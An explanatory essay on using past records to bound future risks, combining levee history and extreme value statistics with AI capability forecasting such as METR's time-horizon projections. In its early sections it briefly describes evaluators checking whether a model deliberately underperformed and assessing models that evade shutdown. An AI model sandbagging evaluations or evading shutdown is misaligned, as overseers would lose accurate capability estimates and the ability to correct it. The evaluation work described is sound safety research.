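# Whether past AI capability trends can bound future risks and shocks

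## What it means to bound the future from a past record

Planners in many fields use a *record* of past observations to decide how bad a future to prepare for. Engineers size levees from old floods, banks hold capital against losses like those of earlier crashes, and people who assess AI systems look at how fast those systems have improved. Planners use the record to set a *bound*, which is a level they claim a future value will not exceed, with a stated probability and over a stated period. Whether the record can support the bound depends on which feature of the record they use and on how the process that produced it behaves.

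The levees of the lower Mississippi are an old example of using a past record to bound the future. Until 1927, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *MRT Levees*, the people responsible for them tried to control floods by building high enough to withstand the last great flood on record. After record-breaking floods in 1912 and 1913, the Mississippi River Commission, the federal body that set levee standards, adopted a new height and cross-section. The 1914 standard called for a typical levee near Greenville, Mississippi, to be 22 feet high, up from 8 feet in 1882, and to contain about thirteen times as much earth. The system was nearly complete by the end of 1926. Then months of rain sent three waves of floodwater down the valley. The river broke through the levees in hundreds of places, and by late April 1927 it covered nearly 23,000 square miles.

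In November 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and used the trend from earlier models to estimate what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later. It was concerned about two dangers, models that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and models that can acquire resources, keep them and evade shutdown. METR measured how long a software task the model could complete, based on the time the task would take a skilled human. The result was in line with the earlier trend, which METR then extended to April 2026 on aggressive assumptions. The worst-case figure, 13 hours and 25 minutes, still fell short of what METR thought either danger would require. METR judged the risk low but could not rule out a *trend break*, meaning a lasting change in the trend's rate or a jump away from it.

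The levee builders expected future floods to stay close to a level the river had already reached, while METR expected new models to outperform older ones and tried to estimate by how much.

### Three inferences from a record

Reasoning from a past maximum to a future one uses only the largest observed value, or the few largest, to conclude that values over some coming period will stay below that level or exceed it by no more than some allowance. For example, the YMD Levee Board's *Levee History* records that Dabney, the chief engineer of a levee district in the upper Mississippi Delta, raised the levees to two feet above the high-water mark. In AI testing, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst few requests in a small test to estimate how risky the worst of many thousands of requests to a model will be, assuming that both sets come from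 the same distribution. A past maximum becomes a bound only when it is given a period and a probability. Theாclaim "No flood will pass the 1913 level" has neither, and it becomes less believable the longer the levee has to stand.

To project a past trend, a forecaster fits a curve to dated observations and reads off the level at a future date. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many AI tests into one capability scale, found that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so three more years at that rate would add about 1.65 units. To turn such an estimate into a bound, the forecaster must also work out how far above it the level might go, as METR did when it took a figure near the top of a range of simulated futures. Such a range covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster has put into the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software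 Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, projected when AI systems would manage tasks that take a person a month. It warned that the projection left out most of the uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test results carry over to other work.

Inferring danger from a capability level takes a further step. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two. But it argues that people usually want to know what height of the line corresponds to important outcomes in the world, which the line doesn't show. METR treated this as a separate judgement and relied on experience with earlier systems, which had usually done worse in messy real settings than on tests. Agents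 that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

Inferring a low future risk from an absence of past disasters relies on much less data, only a count of zero over some amount of exposure. The conclusion is about the probability of a disaster and involves no measured level. *The Mississippi River & Tributaries Project*, an account of the flood-control system that Congress authorised after 1927, reports that no levee built to the commission's standards had ever failed, through nine significant floods between 1937 and 2008. METR likewise knew of no incident, in broad use of earlier, similar systems, in which agents had tried to hide their general software abilities. It counted this as one reason to doubt that the new model had underperformed on purpose. The strength of such evidence depends on how severely conditions have tested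 the system and on whether anyone would have noticed a failure. A broken levee is hard to miss, but METR conceded that it was unclear whether direct evidence of deliberate underperformance would turn up even if it was happening.

These inferences are easy to confuse because they can all use the same data. Someone with forty years of flood peaks can take the highest, fit a line through them, or count the years without a breach. But the same evidence may support one conclusion and weaken another. A steady upward trend supports a projection and undermines any claim that the past maximum will hold. It also weakens the argument from an absence of disasters, since the water was lower in those years than the trend projects for the future.

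### Bounds and safety margins

A *safety margin* is the distance a planner keeps between the expected or measured level and the level at which harm begins. On a levee, much of this margin is freeboard, the extra height above the flood for which the engineers designed. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers gives the authorised minimum on the Mississippi below Cairo, Illinois, as three feet, with up to 5.7 feet around New Orleans because of wave wash and storm surges. According to the National Academies, a levee built exactly to the height of the 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, would not necessarily survive that flood, because of waves, wind and other uncertainties. Three extra feet reduce the chance of flooding to roughly 1 in 230 a year on average. That calculation assumes that the estimate of the 100-year flood is correct. If the estimate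 is too low, the flood itself takes up some of the three feet, which leaves less for waves and wind.

After 1927 the engineers stopped using the last great flood as their standard and designed for a hypothetical one, as *Designing the Project Flood* (2011) describes. Weather Bureau meteorologists combined the largest flood on the Ohio with the largest predicted crests on three other rivers, all arriving together, and got 2.4 million cubic feet per second at Cairo. A later version, adopted in 1956, combined three real storms at three-day intervals: the 1937 storm with 10% more runoff, then the 1950 storm, then the 1938 storm with its centre moved 90 miles north and its rainfall pattern rotated by 20 degrees. A bound built this way can exceed anything in the record, though its components still come from the record.

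A bound also applies only to the quantity it was calculated for. In 1937 the flow at Cairo was 2.1 million cubic feet per second, well below the 1928 design figure, but the water reached 59.51 feet on the gauge, half a foot above the height the designers had set for the larger flood.

### Stationarity, and the claim that it is dead

A process is *stationary* if the probabilities of its outcomes do not change over time. A river can flood higher than ever before even if its flooding is stationary. A process is *non-stationary* if those probabilities change, whether through slow drift, a sudden jump, or feedback, as when people respond to the process in ways that change it.

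*Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008), a short article in *Science*, is the best-known statement of what this means for planners. Milly and colleagues wrote that water managers throughout the developed world had designed and run their systems on the assumption of stationarity, the idea that nature fluctuates within an "unchanging envelope of variability". Under that assumption, an engineer can estimate the probability of a given flood peak from past measurements, and the estimate holds for the life of the dam. They argued that climate change was now altering rainfall and river flow so much, and in so many places, that stationarity should no longer be the default assumption. The world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, according to the figure given for the article, and planners expect such works to last for decades.

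Hydrologists already knew that rivers change, but Dabney had dealt with a change that the levee builders themselves were causing. Water that used to spread over the Arkansas lowlands now stayed between the levees on the two banks, so both levees had to be raised. According to the YMD Levee Board, levee officials regarded the flood of 1897 as the first to show accurately how high the water would rise once levees had closed off the basins opposite. A flood in 1903 seemed to confirm Dabney's calculations, until the floods of 1912 and 1913. He was surely right to distrust the older high-water marks, but that left him very few floods from which to judge the changed river.

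In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues answered hydrologists who had disputed both their use of the word and the case for abandoning the assumption. They agreed that their profession had long corrected for dams, drainage and deforestation, with methods that it could try out on one watershed after another. Climate change was a different problem, they argued, because it acts on the whole globe and there is no other globe on which to practise. They also set out a simple way to write a changing process:

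Z(t) = a(t) + b(t) · z(t)

Here z is a random part whose probabilities stay fixed, a(t) shifts every outcome up or down over time, and b(t) widens or narrows the spread. If either a or b changes, Z is non-stationary even though z is stationary. When z averages zero, growth in b alone makes the extremes of Z worse without changing its average, so a planner who watches only the average will miss the change.

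Observations are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, so that any one of them is as likely as any other to be the largest. Yearly flood peaks, for example, are exchangeable if shuffling them would lose no useful information. This condition is stricter than stationarity, because wet years can come in runs even on a river whose long-term probabilities never change, and then the order matters. Reasoning from a past maximum to a future one is simplest when future years are exchangeable with past ones.

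AI test results differ from such a pack of cards because later models tend to score higher, so anyone could put most of the results back in order. A forecaster who extends a trend still assumes constancy, but in the rate of growth rather than the level. In the notation above, the forecaster assumes that a(t) will keep rising along the same curve and that the scatter around it will behave as before.

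### How the question reached AI forecasting

AI researchers usually put that assumption in terms of continuity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists "approximate continuity" among the five assumptions on which its safety plan depends. The assumption is that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. The paper uses it to justify anticipating future capabilities by extrapolating trends, rather than preparing for arbitrarily powerful systems at any moment. The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. According to the paper, less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, and at the extreme adequate protection becomes impractical.

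The assumption ties capability to inputs and explicitly leaves out calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort could grow very quickly, and capability that rises smoothly with effort would appear to jump when plotted against time. METR's six-month projection was over calendar time, so METR had to assume that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or especially large increase in computing power during that period.

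There is disagreement about how far extrapolation can go even without a jump. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes extrapolation as well tested in many other fields and often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already perform with minimal competence. The essay argues that the method works badly for tasks they cannot do at all, and that a forecaster who uses nothing else will greatly underestimate what is coming. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a lack of resolved forecasts against which to check the methods among the field's weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction. When METR made its projection in November 2025, it had been making forward-looking projections for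 about eight months.

### The AI measures

An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR mostly pays human experts to do the tasks and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve of success against human time. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%. These times describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them.

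Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single score for each model. One benchmark can't distinguish between models that are all weak enough to fail it or all strong enough to pass it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a statistical method for combining benchmarks in this general way. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI uses its index and METR's time horizon as separate measures of progress.

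*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When the developer does not publish the figure, outsiders estimate it from the number and speed of the chips and the length of the run, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

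*Effective compute* adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let models reach the same performance with fewer operations. Analysts estimate the gain by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach a set level of performance, then multiply training compute by that gain. One estimate cited in the Google DeepMind paper is that the compute language models needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is an eightfold gain over two years. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, or 16-fold over two years, effective compute would rise 128-fold.

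## What a record can bound when the process does not change

Even when the process behind a record never changes and future years are exchangeable with past ones, the record's largest value is a weak upper bound on future values. Statisticians can calculate exactly how weak without knowing anything about the river, market or other source of the data.

### The chance of a new maximum

Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), explains the argument with the weather in Vancouver, where he lived. Before anyone has measured the rainfall of two years, the second is as likely as the first to be the wetter, so it has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record. The third year is equally likely to rank lowest, middle or highest of the three, so its chance is 1/3. In general, if n past values and the next one are exchangeable and never tie, each of the n + 1 values has the same chance of being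 the largest:

P(next value exceeds the maximum of n past values) = 1/(n + 1)

After 100 years of flood measurements, the chance that next year's flood will be the worst yet is 1 in 101. The distribution of flood heights doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only their ranks.

Similar reasoning works for a longer future. Put the n past values and the next N values in one list. The largest of the n + N values is equally likely to fall anywhere in the list, and some future value exceeds the past maximum exactly when the largest falls in the future part. So:

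P(at least one of the next N values exceeds the maximum of n past values) = N/(n + N)

Suppose an engineer has a 100-year record of flood peaks and builds a levee exactly as high as the highest one. The chance that a flood overtops the levee in the next 50 years is 50/150, or one in three.

Compounding the one-year chance of 1/101 over 50 years gives 39%, which is too high because it treats the years as independent when they all share the same old maximum. If that maximum happens to be unusually high, the levee is safer in all 50 years. If it is low, several floods may exceed it, but the levee will already have failed at the first.

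In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, submitted in 1958, Wilks proved the result for independent draws from any continuous distribution and worked out how long an old maximum lasts. The maximum of n values has at least a 95% chance of holding for up to n/19 further observations. A century of flood measurements therefore gives a 95% bound for about five years, and a 95% bound for a levee meant to last 50 years would take 950 years of measurements. The wait for a new maximum also varies widely. After 100 years of data, there is an even chance of a new maximum within the next 100 years, but it takes 1,900 years for the chance to reach 95%. The average wait is infinite, because some records contain a value so extreme that almost nothing will exceed it.

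The bound depends on how long the future period is compared with the past record, and in some fields it is far longer. If a developer tries 1,000 requests on an AI model and then serves a million more of the same kind, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will produce a worse result than any in the test. Jones and colleagues designed their method for this sort of gap, extrapolating from the worst few test requests.

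### Return levels

Engineers often design for a *return level*, the level that a process exceeds with a given probability each year. The best-known example is the 100-year flood, which has a 1% annual chance. According to the United States Geological Survey's *100-Year flood* (2010), the US government chose this flood as the basis for its flood insurance programme in the 1960s. Officials thought it a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation.

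A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so two can arrive less than a century apart, despite the name. If years are independent, the chance of escaping one for 30 years is 0.99^30, or 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage, the figure in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. The chance is 39% over 50 years and 63% over 100 years. Compounding is correct here because the calculation treats the flood level as known and fixed.

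The worst flood in a 100-year record is an unreliable estimate of the 100-year flood. The chance that no flood reaches the true 100-year level in 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) gives about the same probability for the general case, in which the maximum of n values falls short of the true 1-in-n level. An engineer would need 299 years of data to be 95% sure that the worst flood on record was at least a 100-year flood.

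Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they run a computer model of an accident many times with varying inputs. If a fraction γ of all outputs fall below some level, the chance that the largest of N outputs exceeds that level is 1 − γ^N. With 58 runs and γ = 0.95, that chance is about 95%, so engineers take the largest of 58 or 59 outputs as a cautious estimate of the 95% level, which 95% of outputs fall below. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) drew 58 values from a distribution whose true 95% level was 27.7, and the largest was about 45. To test how much the maximum varies, they then drew 1,000 fresh samples of 58. The maximum exceeded 45 in 224 of them, and the highest was 132.

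The method had correctly bounded the level that one output in twenty exceeds, and about three of 58 new runs should exceed that level. But an engineer who read the 45 as a ceiling for the next set of runs would have been wrong more than a fifth of the time, even though the first sample's maximum happened to be fairly high. Before either sample is drawn, the second has an even chance of having the higher maximum. Pál and Makai concluded that the method needs a larger safety margin. A count of zero disasters can support a related bound.

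### Estimating levels beyond the record

Ranks alone cannot give the height of a 1,000-year flood when the record is 50 years long. For that, an engineer has to assume something about the distribution, and extreme value theory offers a reason to choose one family. Suppose the engineer takes the largest of many independent daily flows in each year. As the number of days grows, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, can settle into only one family, the *generalised extreme value distribution*. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, write it as:

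G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here G(x) is the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than x, and any negative value inside the square brackets counts as zero. The location μ moves the distribution up or down, and the scale σ sets how widely the yearly maxima spread. The shape ξ determines how quickly the chance of very large values falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).

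The T-year return level is the x at which G(x) = 1 − 1/T. Solving for it gives:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ) · ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

or μ − σ · ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when ξ is zero. Take a river with location 100 and scale 20, in whatever units, and a shape of 0.2. For the 100-year level, −ln(0.99) is 0.01005, which becomes 2.51 when raised to the power of −0.2. The level is 100 + 100 × 1.51, or 251. The same steps with other shapes and periods give very different levels:

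| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 136 | 160 | 175 | 200 |
| 0 | 145 | 192 | 238 | none |
| 0.2 | 157 | 251 | 398 | none |

The distribution has a finite upper limit only if the shape is negative. That limit is μ − σ/ξ, which is 200 in this example. If the true shape is zero, the river exceeds 200 about once in 149 years, and if it is 0.2, about once in 33 years.

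The three rivers look much alike over a decade, so a short record barely determines the shape. *On tail trend detection* (de Haan, Klein Tank and Neves, 2011) gives the variance of a common estimator that uses only the k largest values in the data. For shapes near zero, the estimator's standard error is about 1/√k in large samples. With the 30 largest values that is 0.18, so an estimate of zero would have a 95% range from about −0.36 to 0.36. Every shape in the table falls within that range. Halving the standard error takes four times as many large values, and they must still be a small part of the data, because the theory describes only the tail.

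*Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (Bader, 2016) discusses ways to get more information from a short record. Analysts can use several of the largest values from each year, or every value above a high threshold. That reduces the random error, but if they include values that aren't extreme enough, the distribution no longer fits and the estimates become biased. They can also pool data from nearby sites and assume that some parameters are the same at every site. The pooled sites often record the same storms, however, so ten gauges with 30 years of data each provide less information than 300 independent years.

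The uncertainty can be large even for the 100-year flood. For one gauge on the Big Piney River, USGS puts the 90% range for that flood at 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, a difference of 2.25 feet in water height. Estimates for rarer floods depend more heavily on the shape of the distribution fitted to the record.

A single year of data can greatly change an estimate of how rare a flood is, as happened with the River Lune in north-west England. Barlow and colleagues had 48 yearly maxima from a gauge near Lancaster, from 1968 to 2015. In December 2015 the Lune reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest peak flow on record for any UK river. The distribution fitted to the earlier years had a shape parameter of −0.07 and put a flood of that size at about once in 2,600 years. Including the 2015 flood raised the shape parameter to 0.04 and changed the estimate to once in 188 years.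 The river had also exceeded the model's estimated upper limit in 1995, when the model was fitted only to data from before that flood. Barlow and colleagues also let the location parameter change over time and found no statistically significant trend, so a changing river is not the obvious explanation.

### The Lucretius problem

In a passage from *Antifragile* quoted by the blog Farnam Street, Nassim Taleb criticises risk managers who treat the worst recession, war or interest-rate move on record as an exact estimate of the worst to come. He objects that the worst event on record exceeded the previous worst when it happened, so the same method would have failed just before it. He calls this the *Lucretius problem*, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. In their preface to NIST's *Extreme Value Theory and Applications*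 (1994), a volume of conference proceedings, the editors similarly wrote that for many phenomena new records are bound to come, so a design based on the past worst case leaves people unprepared.

Taleb is right that the past maximum is a poor upper bound on future values. Unless the first observation is still the largest, the current maximum exceeded an earlier one. But this is true of any random sequence, and a planner can't use it to estimate how soon the next record will come. For exchangeable values, the expected number of record highs in n observations, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which *Extremes and Records* (2019) approximates as ln n + 0.58 for large n. The sum grows without limit but very slowly, to about 7.5 records in 1,000 observations and 14.4 in a million.

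Glick checked this against 65 years of Vancouver weather, for which the formula predicts 4.76 records. For each calendar month, he counted record highs and record lows in rainfall and in hours of sunshine, reading the years both forwards and backwards. The counts averaged 4.77 for rainfall and 4.67 for sunshine. The agreement is partly luck, since he was counting the same figures in several ways and the weather station had moved more than once. People he asked usually guessed that there would be more than five records.

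He also described a case where the formula fails. Athletes in British competitions had broken records far more often than yearly rainfall at Oxford had, because recruitment and training had improved while rainfall had not changed much. Statisticians can test for such changes by counting records. The probability of ten or more record highs in 100 exchangeable observations is below 5%, so a series with that many probably has a trend or some other order. In that case, 1/(n + 1) is too low.

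When a process is stable, its past maximum can bound future values with a probability we can calculate. For example, the worst flood in 100 years has a 67% chance of remaining the worst through the next 50. Regulators reason this way about pollution. *predIntNparConfLevel*, a page of the EnvStats software documentation, gives a 2009 example from the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency that uses 18 measurements of a solvent in background wells to judge the next four at another well. If the regulator sets the limit at the largest of the 18, equally clean water has a 4/22, or 18%, chance of exceeding it, and the regulator can decide whether that false alarm rate is too high.

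The size of the next record is harder to bound than its timing, and inferring size from frequency is the step that a short run of data supports least. In the river example, a yearly maximum that passes the 100-year level does so by about 7 units on average if the shape is −0.2, by 20 if it is zero and by 63 if it is 0.2. If an engineer adds a margin of 20 units to the 100-year level, a flood will exceed the margin only about once in 3,000 years if the shape is −0.2. If the shape is 0.2, most floods that reach the 100-year level will exceed the margin too.

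### Analysing a record because of an extreme

These calculations assume that the date of the analysis does not depend on the data. But Barlow and colleagues point out that British flood agencies reassess the risk after major floods, so the record they analyse then ends with an extreme.

Suppose, for example, that a river has a 1 in 10 chance of a damaging flood each year. An analyst waits for the first flood, counts the years up to and including it, and estimates the yearly chance as one divided by that count. The estimate is correct if the flood comes in the tenth year, but it is 100% if the flood comes in the first. On average, the estimate is about 26%, more than twice the true chance.

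Leaving out the final flood makes the estimate too low instead. Barlow and colleagues calculated both errors for exponentially distributed data, assuming the agency orders a study as soon as a flood passes a fixed height. If that height is the true 100-year level, their formulas give return levels that are on average 17% too high with the last flood included and 5% too low without it. The overestimate is largest, at about 40%, when the height is roughly the 1-in-7-year level, because the record is then usually very short.

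The bias also depends on what triggers a study. If the agency instead recalculates its return level every year and orders a study when a flood exceeds the latest estimate, the bias disappears for exponential data. In simulations with the generalised extreme value distribution, the bias was usually smaller than under the fixed trigger. A real agency probably follows some unwritten mixture of the two rules, so analysts can't correct the bias by subtracting a known amount.

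Barlow and colleagues proposed keeping the last flood in the data but accounting for the fact that it prompted the study. Their fullest version assumes that the final value passed the trigger and the earlier ones did not, and uses only how far above or below the trigger they were. For the Lune, with a trigger halfway between the 1995 and 2015 floods, this gave a shape of −0.04, compared with 0.04 from the standard method and −0.07 without the last flood. The estimated 200-year level was only slightly higher than it had been before 2015. They concluded that engineers who ignored the reason for the study would substantially overbuild.

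That is good advice on average, but just after a flood an analyst can't tell whether it applies. After the 1995 flood, the standard estimate of the 200-year level jumped so far that the bottom of its 95% range was above almost every earlier estimate. Estimates stayed fairly stable at the higher level in the following years, even though the jump had looked like an overreaction. Barlow and colleagues think the shape estimated before the flood had been too low.

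## How a changing process breaks the bound

A correctly calculated bound can fail if the process later changes. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) lists gradual and sudden changes in the mean, variance and shape of a distribution. People can also change a process by responding to the bound. These changes have different effects, which are easiest to compare on one river, the river with location 100, scale 20 and shape zero. Its yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. Its 100-year level is 192, and an engineer builds a levee to that height.

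### Drift in the average

Suppose the location now rises by 1 unit a year while the scale stays at 20. The chance of a flood above the levee in year t is:

p(t) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(192 − 100 − t)/20))

The drift is small compared with the ordinary variation between years, which has a standard deviation of about 26 units. But t is inside an exponential, so the yearly chance doubles about every 14 years. Compounding the yearly chances gives the chance of at least one flood over the levee:

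| Year | Chance in that year | At least one flood by then | The same without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 13% | 10% |
| 25 | 3.4% | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 11.5% | 90% | 39% |

In 25 years, the levee faces as much flood risk as it would in 50 years on a stable river. The average wait for the first flood above it falls from 100 years to about 30. The change would be hard to notice in the first decade, because the chance of a flood by year 10 is only 3 percentage points higher than on a stable river. A safety margin of 20 units would help for a while, but after 20 years the annual chance of a flood above 212 would be 1%, the same as the original chance of a flood above 192.

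### Wider variation and heavier tails

Drift multiplies the chances of all very rare floods by about the same factor. A wider spread or a heavier tail multiplies the chances of the rarest floods by more than those of less rare ones. The table compares the original river with three altered versions, one with the location raised by 20, one with the scale raised from 20 to 30, and one with the shape raised from 0 to 0.2.

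| River | Yearly chance of passing 145 | Of passing 192 | Of passing 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Location up by 20 | 25% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| Scale up to 30 | 20% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Shape up to 0.2 | 14% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

When the scale rises to 30, the old 10-year flood becomes twice as frequent and the old 1,000-year flood ten times as frequent. The average yearly maximum rises only from 112 to 117.

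The heavier tail is even harder to notice. Floods above 145 go from one year in ten to one in seven, which could be mistaken for bad luck over a few decades, but the 1,000-year flood becomes 13 times as likely. Even 30 large values aren't enough to distinguish the two tail shapes.

### A jump to a new regime

If the location rose by 50 units all at once in the first year, the chance of a flood above the levee would be 11.5% each year and 99.8% over 50 years. With the gradual rise, which reached the same location by year 50, the chance over the whole period was 90%.

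A jump also makes most of the record irrelevant. Five years afterwards, the planner has only five observations from the new regime, and the next year has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding all of them, even if the earlier record spans centuries. Slater and colleagues note that the cause of a step change may be apparent, as when a reservoir fills, while the causes of gradual change are often harder to identify. A planner may therefore know exactly when to restart the record but still have too little data. The record may also contain no sign of a jump that has not happened yet.

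Some historical data already mix several regimes. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, give the example of rain from weather fronts and rain from convective storms, such as thunderstorms. If the convective rain has the heavier tail, it will eventually produce nearly all the new records. If it accounts for a fraction p of n observations, only about np of them are much use for predicting future records. When p is a tenth, a century of yearly maxima contains about ten useful observations, even if the climate is stable.

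### Feedback from the bound

With feedback, the size of the change depends on how planners respond to it. On the lower Mississippi, levees along one bank raised the water against the other. Suppose each extra foot of levee raises flood peaks by f feet. Building h feet higher then adds only (1 − f)h feet of protection, so an engineer who needs m more feet of protection must build m/(1 − f) feet higher. If f is 0.5, the levee must rise by 2m feet, and if f is 1 or more, no height is enough. Engineers can't estimate f from floods that came before the levees, because no levees were raising the water then.

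Feedback can also change how much harm a given flood does. Fischer, Sippel and Knutti (2021), in *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes*, attribute much of the damage from unprecedented weather to people's tendency to adapt only to intensities they have already experienced. Even in a stable climate, the worst event of a 70-year life has a 30% chance of being exceeded within the next 30 years. *Increasing extreme precipitation variability plays a key role in future record-shattering event probability* adds that human control over the natural environment can dull the memory of disasters and create a false sense of security. If people then build homes closer to the river, harm begins at a lower water level even though the floods are no larger.

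### Why faster change breaks records by more

In a stable process, the chance of a new record in year n is 1/n, so records become rarer. A steady trend prevents the chance from falling towards zero. For normally distributed yearly values with standard deviation s and a mean that rises by ν a year, Fischer, Bador and colleagues give this approximation for slow trends and large n:

P(record in year n) ≈ 1/n + (ν/s) · (2√π/e²) · √(ln(n²/8π))

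The second term changes very little as n grows. With n = 100 and a trend of 0.04 standard deviations a year, the chance of a record is 5.7%, compared with 1% without a trend. The trend in the levee example is about that fast, but its yearly maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, so the figure is slightly different and the chance levels off at 4.9% a year as the record lengthens.

This difference affected the odds of a 1990 bet, associated with the climate scientist James Hansen, on whether one of the next three years would be the hottest in a century. Fischer, Bador and colleagues put the chance at around 5% for a stationary climate with independent years. With warming and the tendency of warm years to follow one another, the chance could have been as high as 75%. The record fell that year. On land, all-time daily heat records in 2016–2024 were about four times as frequent as they would have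 been in a stationary climate.

The speed of change also affects how far a new record can exceed the old one. Suppose a river's floods cannot exceed 200 units, and the highest so far reached 195. While the river is stable, no flood can beat that record by more than 5 units. If the whole distribution rises by 1 unit a year, the limit will be 220 after 20 years, and a flood could then beat the 195 record by 25. At 2 units a year, it could beat the record by 45. When change is slow, smaller records are more likely to raise the maximum before the distribution has moved far.

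Distributions without an upper limit also produce more large jumps when change is faster. After a century of data from the original Gumbel river, the next year has a 0.3% chance of beating the record by at least 25 units. The chance is 1.5% if the location has risen by 1 unit a year throughout, and 2.9% if it has risen by 2 units a year. Here the increase comes almost entirely from more frequent records, since 29% to 31% of new records have margins that large at each of these speeds. If a rise of 1 unit a year then stops, the chance falls from 1.5% to 0.7% within 20 years, even though the location stays at its highest level.

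Fischer, Sippel and Knutti found the same dependence on speed in climate models. The probability of *record-shattering* events, which beat the previous record by a large margin, depended on the rate of warming rather than the level. In high-emission scenarios, week-long heat extremes that break records by at least three standard deviations were two to seven times as probable in 2021–2050, and three to 21 times as probable in 2051–2080, as in the three decades before 2021.

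Their paper appeared on 26 July 2021, shortly after a heatwave of this kind in the Pacific Northwest of North America. It peaked at 49.6°C, according to Fischer (2022) in *Extremes and record-breaking events in a warming climate*. The five-day temperature there broke the previous record by one of the six largest margins over land between 2000 and 2024, measured in standard deviations. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2021) called the heatwave a prime example of the events in the study. A bound based on the region's highest past temperature would have been far too low.

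If warming slows, records should become less frequent. Fischer, Bador and colleagues report that by the end of the century, all-time daily heat records on land would be 15.7 times as likely as in a stationary climate under a high-emission scenario. Under two low-emission scenarios, records would be 2.9 and 1.8 times as likely, both below today's level. In statistical examples for the Pacific Northwest, they also found that greater variability made record-shattering heat more likely, and that a warming trend mattered more for distributions with an upper limit than for heavy-tailed ones.

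A record can fall by a large margin even when the underlying process hasn't changed. Record margins tend to grow over time in a stationary process with a heavy tail, and daily rainfall is typically heavy-tailed. A large jump can also be unlikely even when there is a trend. *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* examined the year when the global sea surface temperature beat its previous record by about a quarter of a degree. The study found 11 such jumps in 11,070 simulated years covering 2000–2040, or about one in 1,006 years, though its estimate from observations was roughly twice that rate.

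### Guarantees without exchangeability

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a statistical guarantee survives when the future is not exchangeable with the past. Conformal prediction uses a forecasting model's past errors to put a range around its next prediction. The statistician tests the model on n observations kept out of its training and makes the range wide enough to include a chosen share of the errors. The earlier rule for record floods applies to these errors too, so if the past and next observations are exchangeable, a range that extends as far from the prediction as the largest error misses the next value with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1).

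Coverage is the probability that the range contains the next value. Without exchangeability, Barber and colleagues prove that:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + ... + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + ... + wₙ)

The statistician chooses each weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities for the whole sequence would change if observation i swapped places with the future one. It is a *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the observations are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of observation i and the future value. If they are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost.

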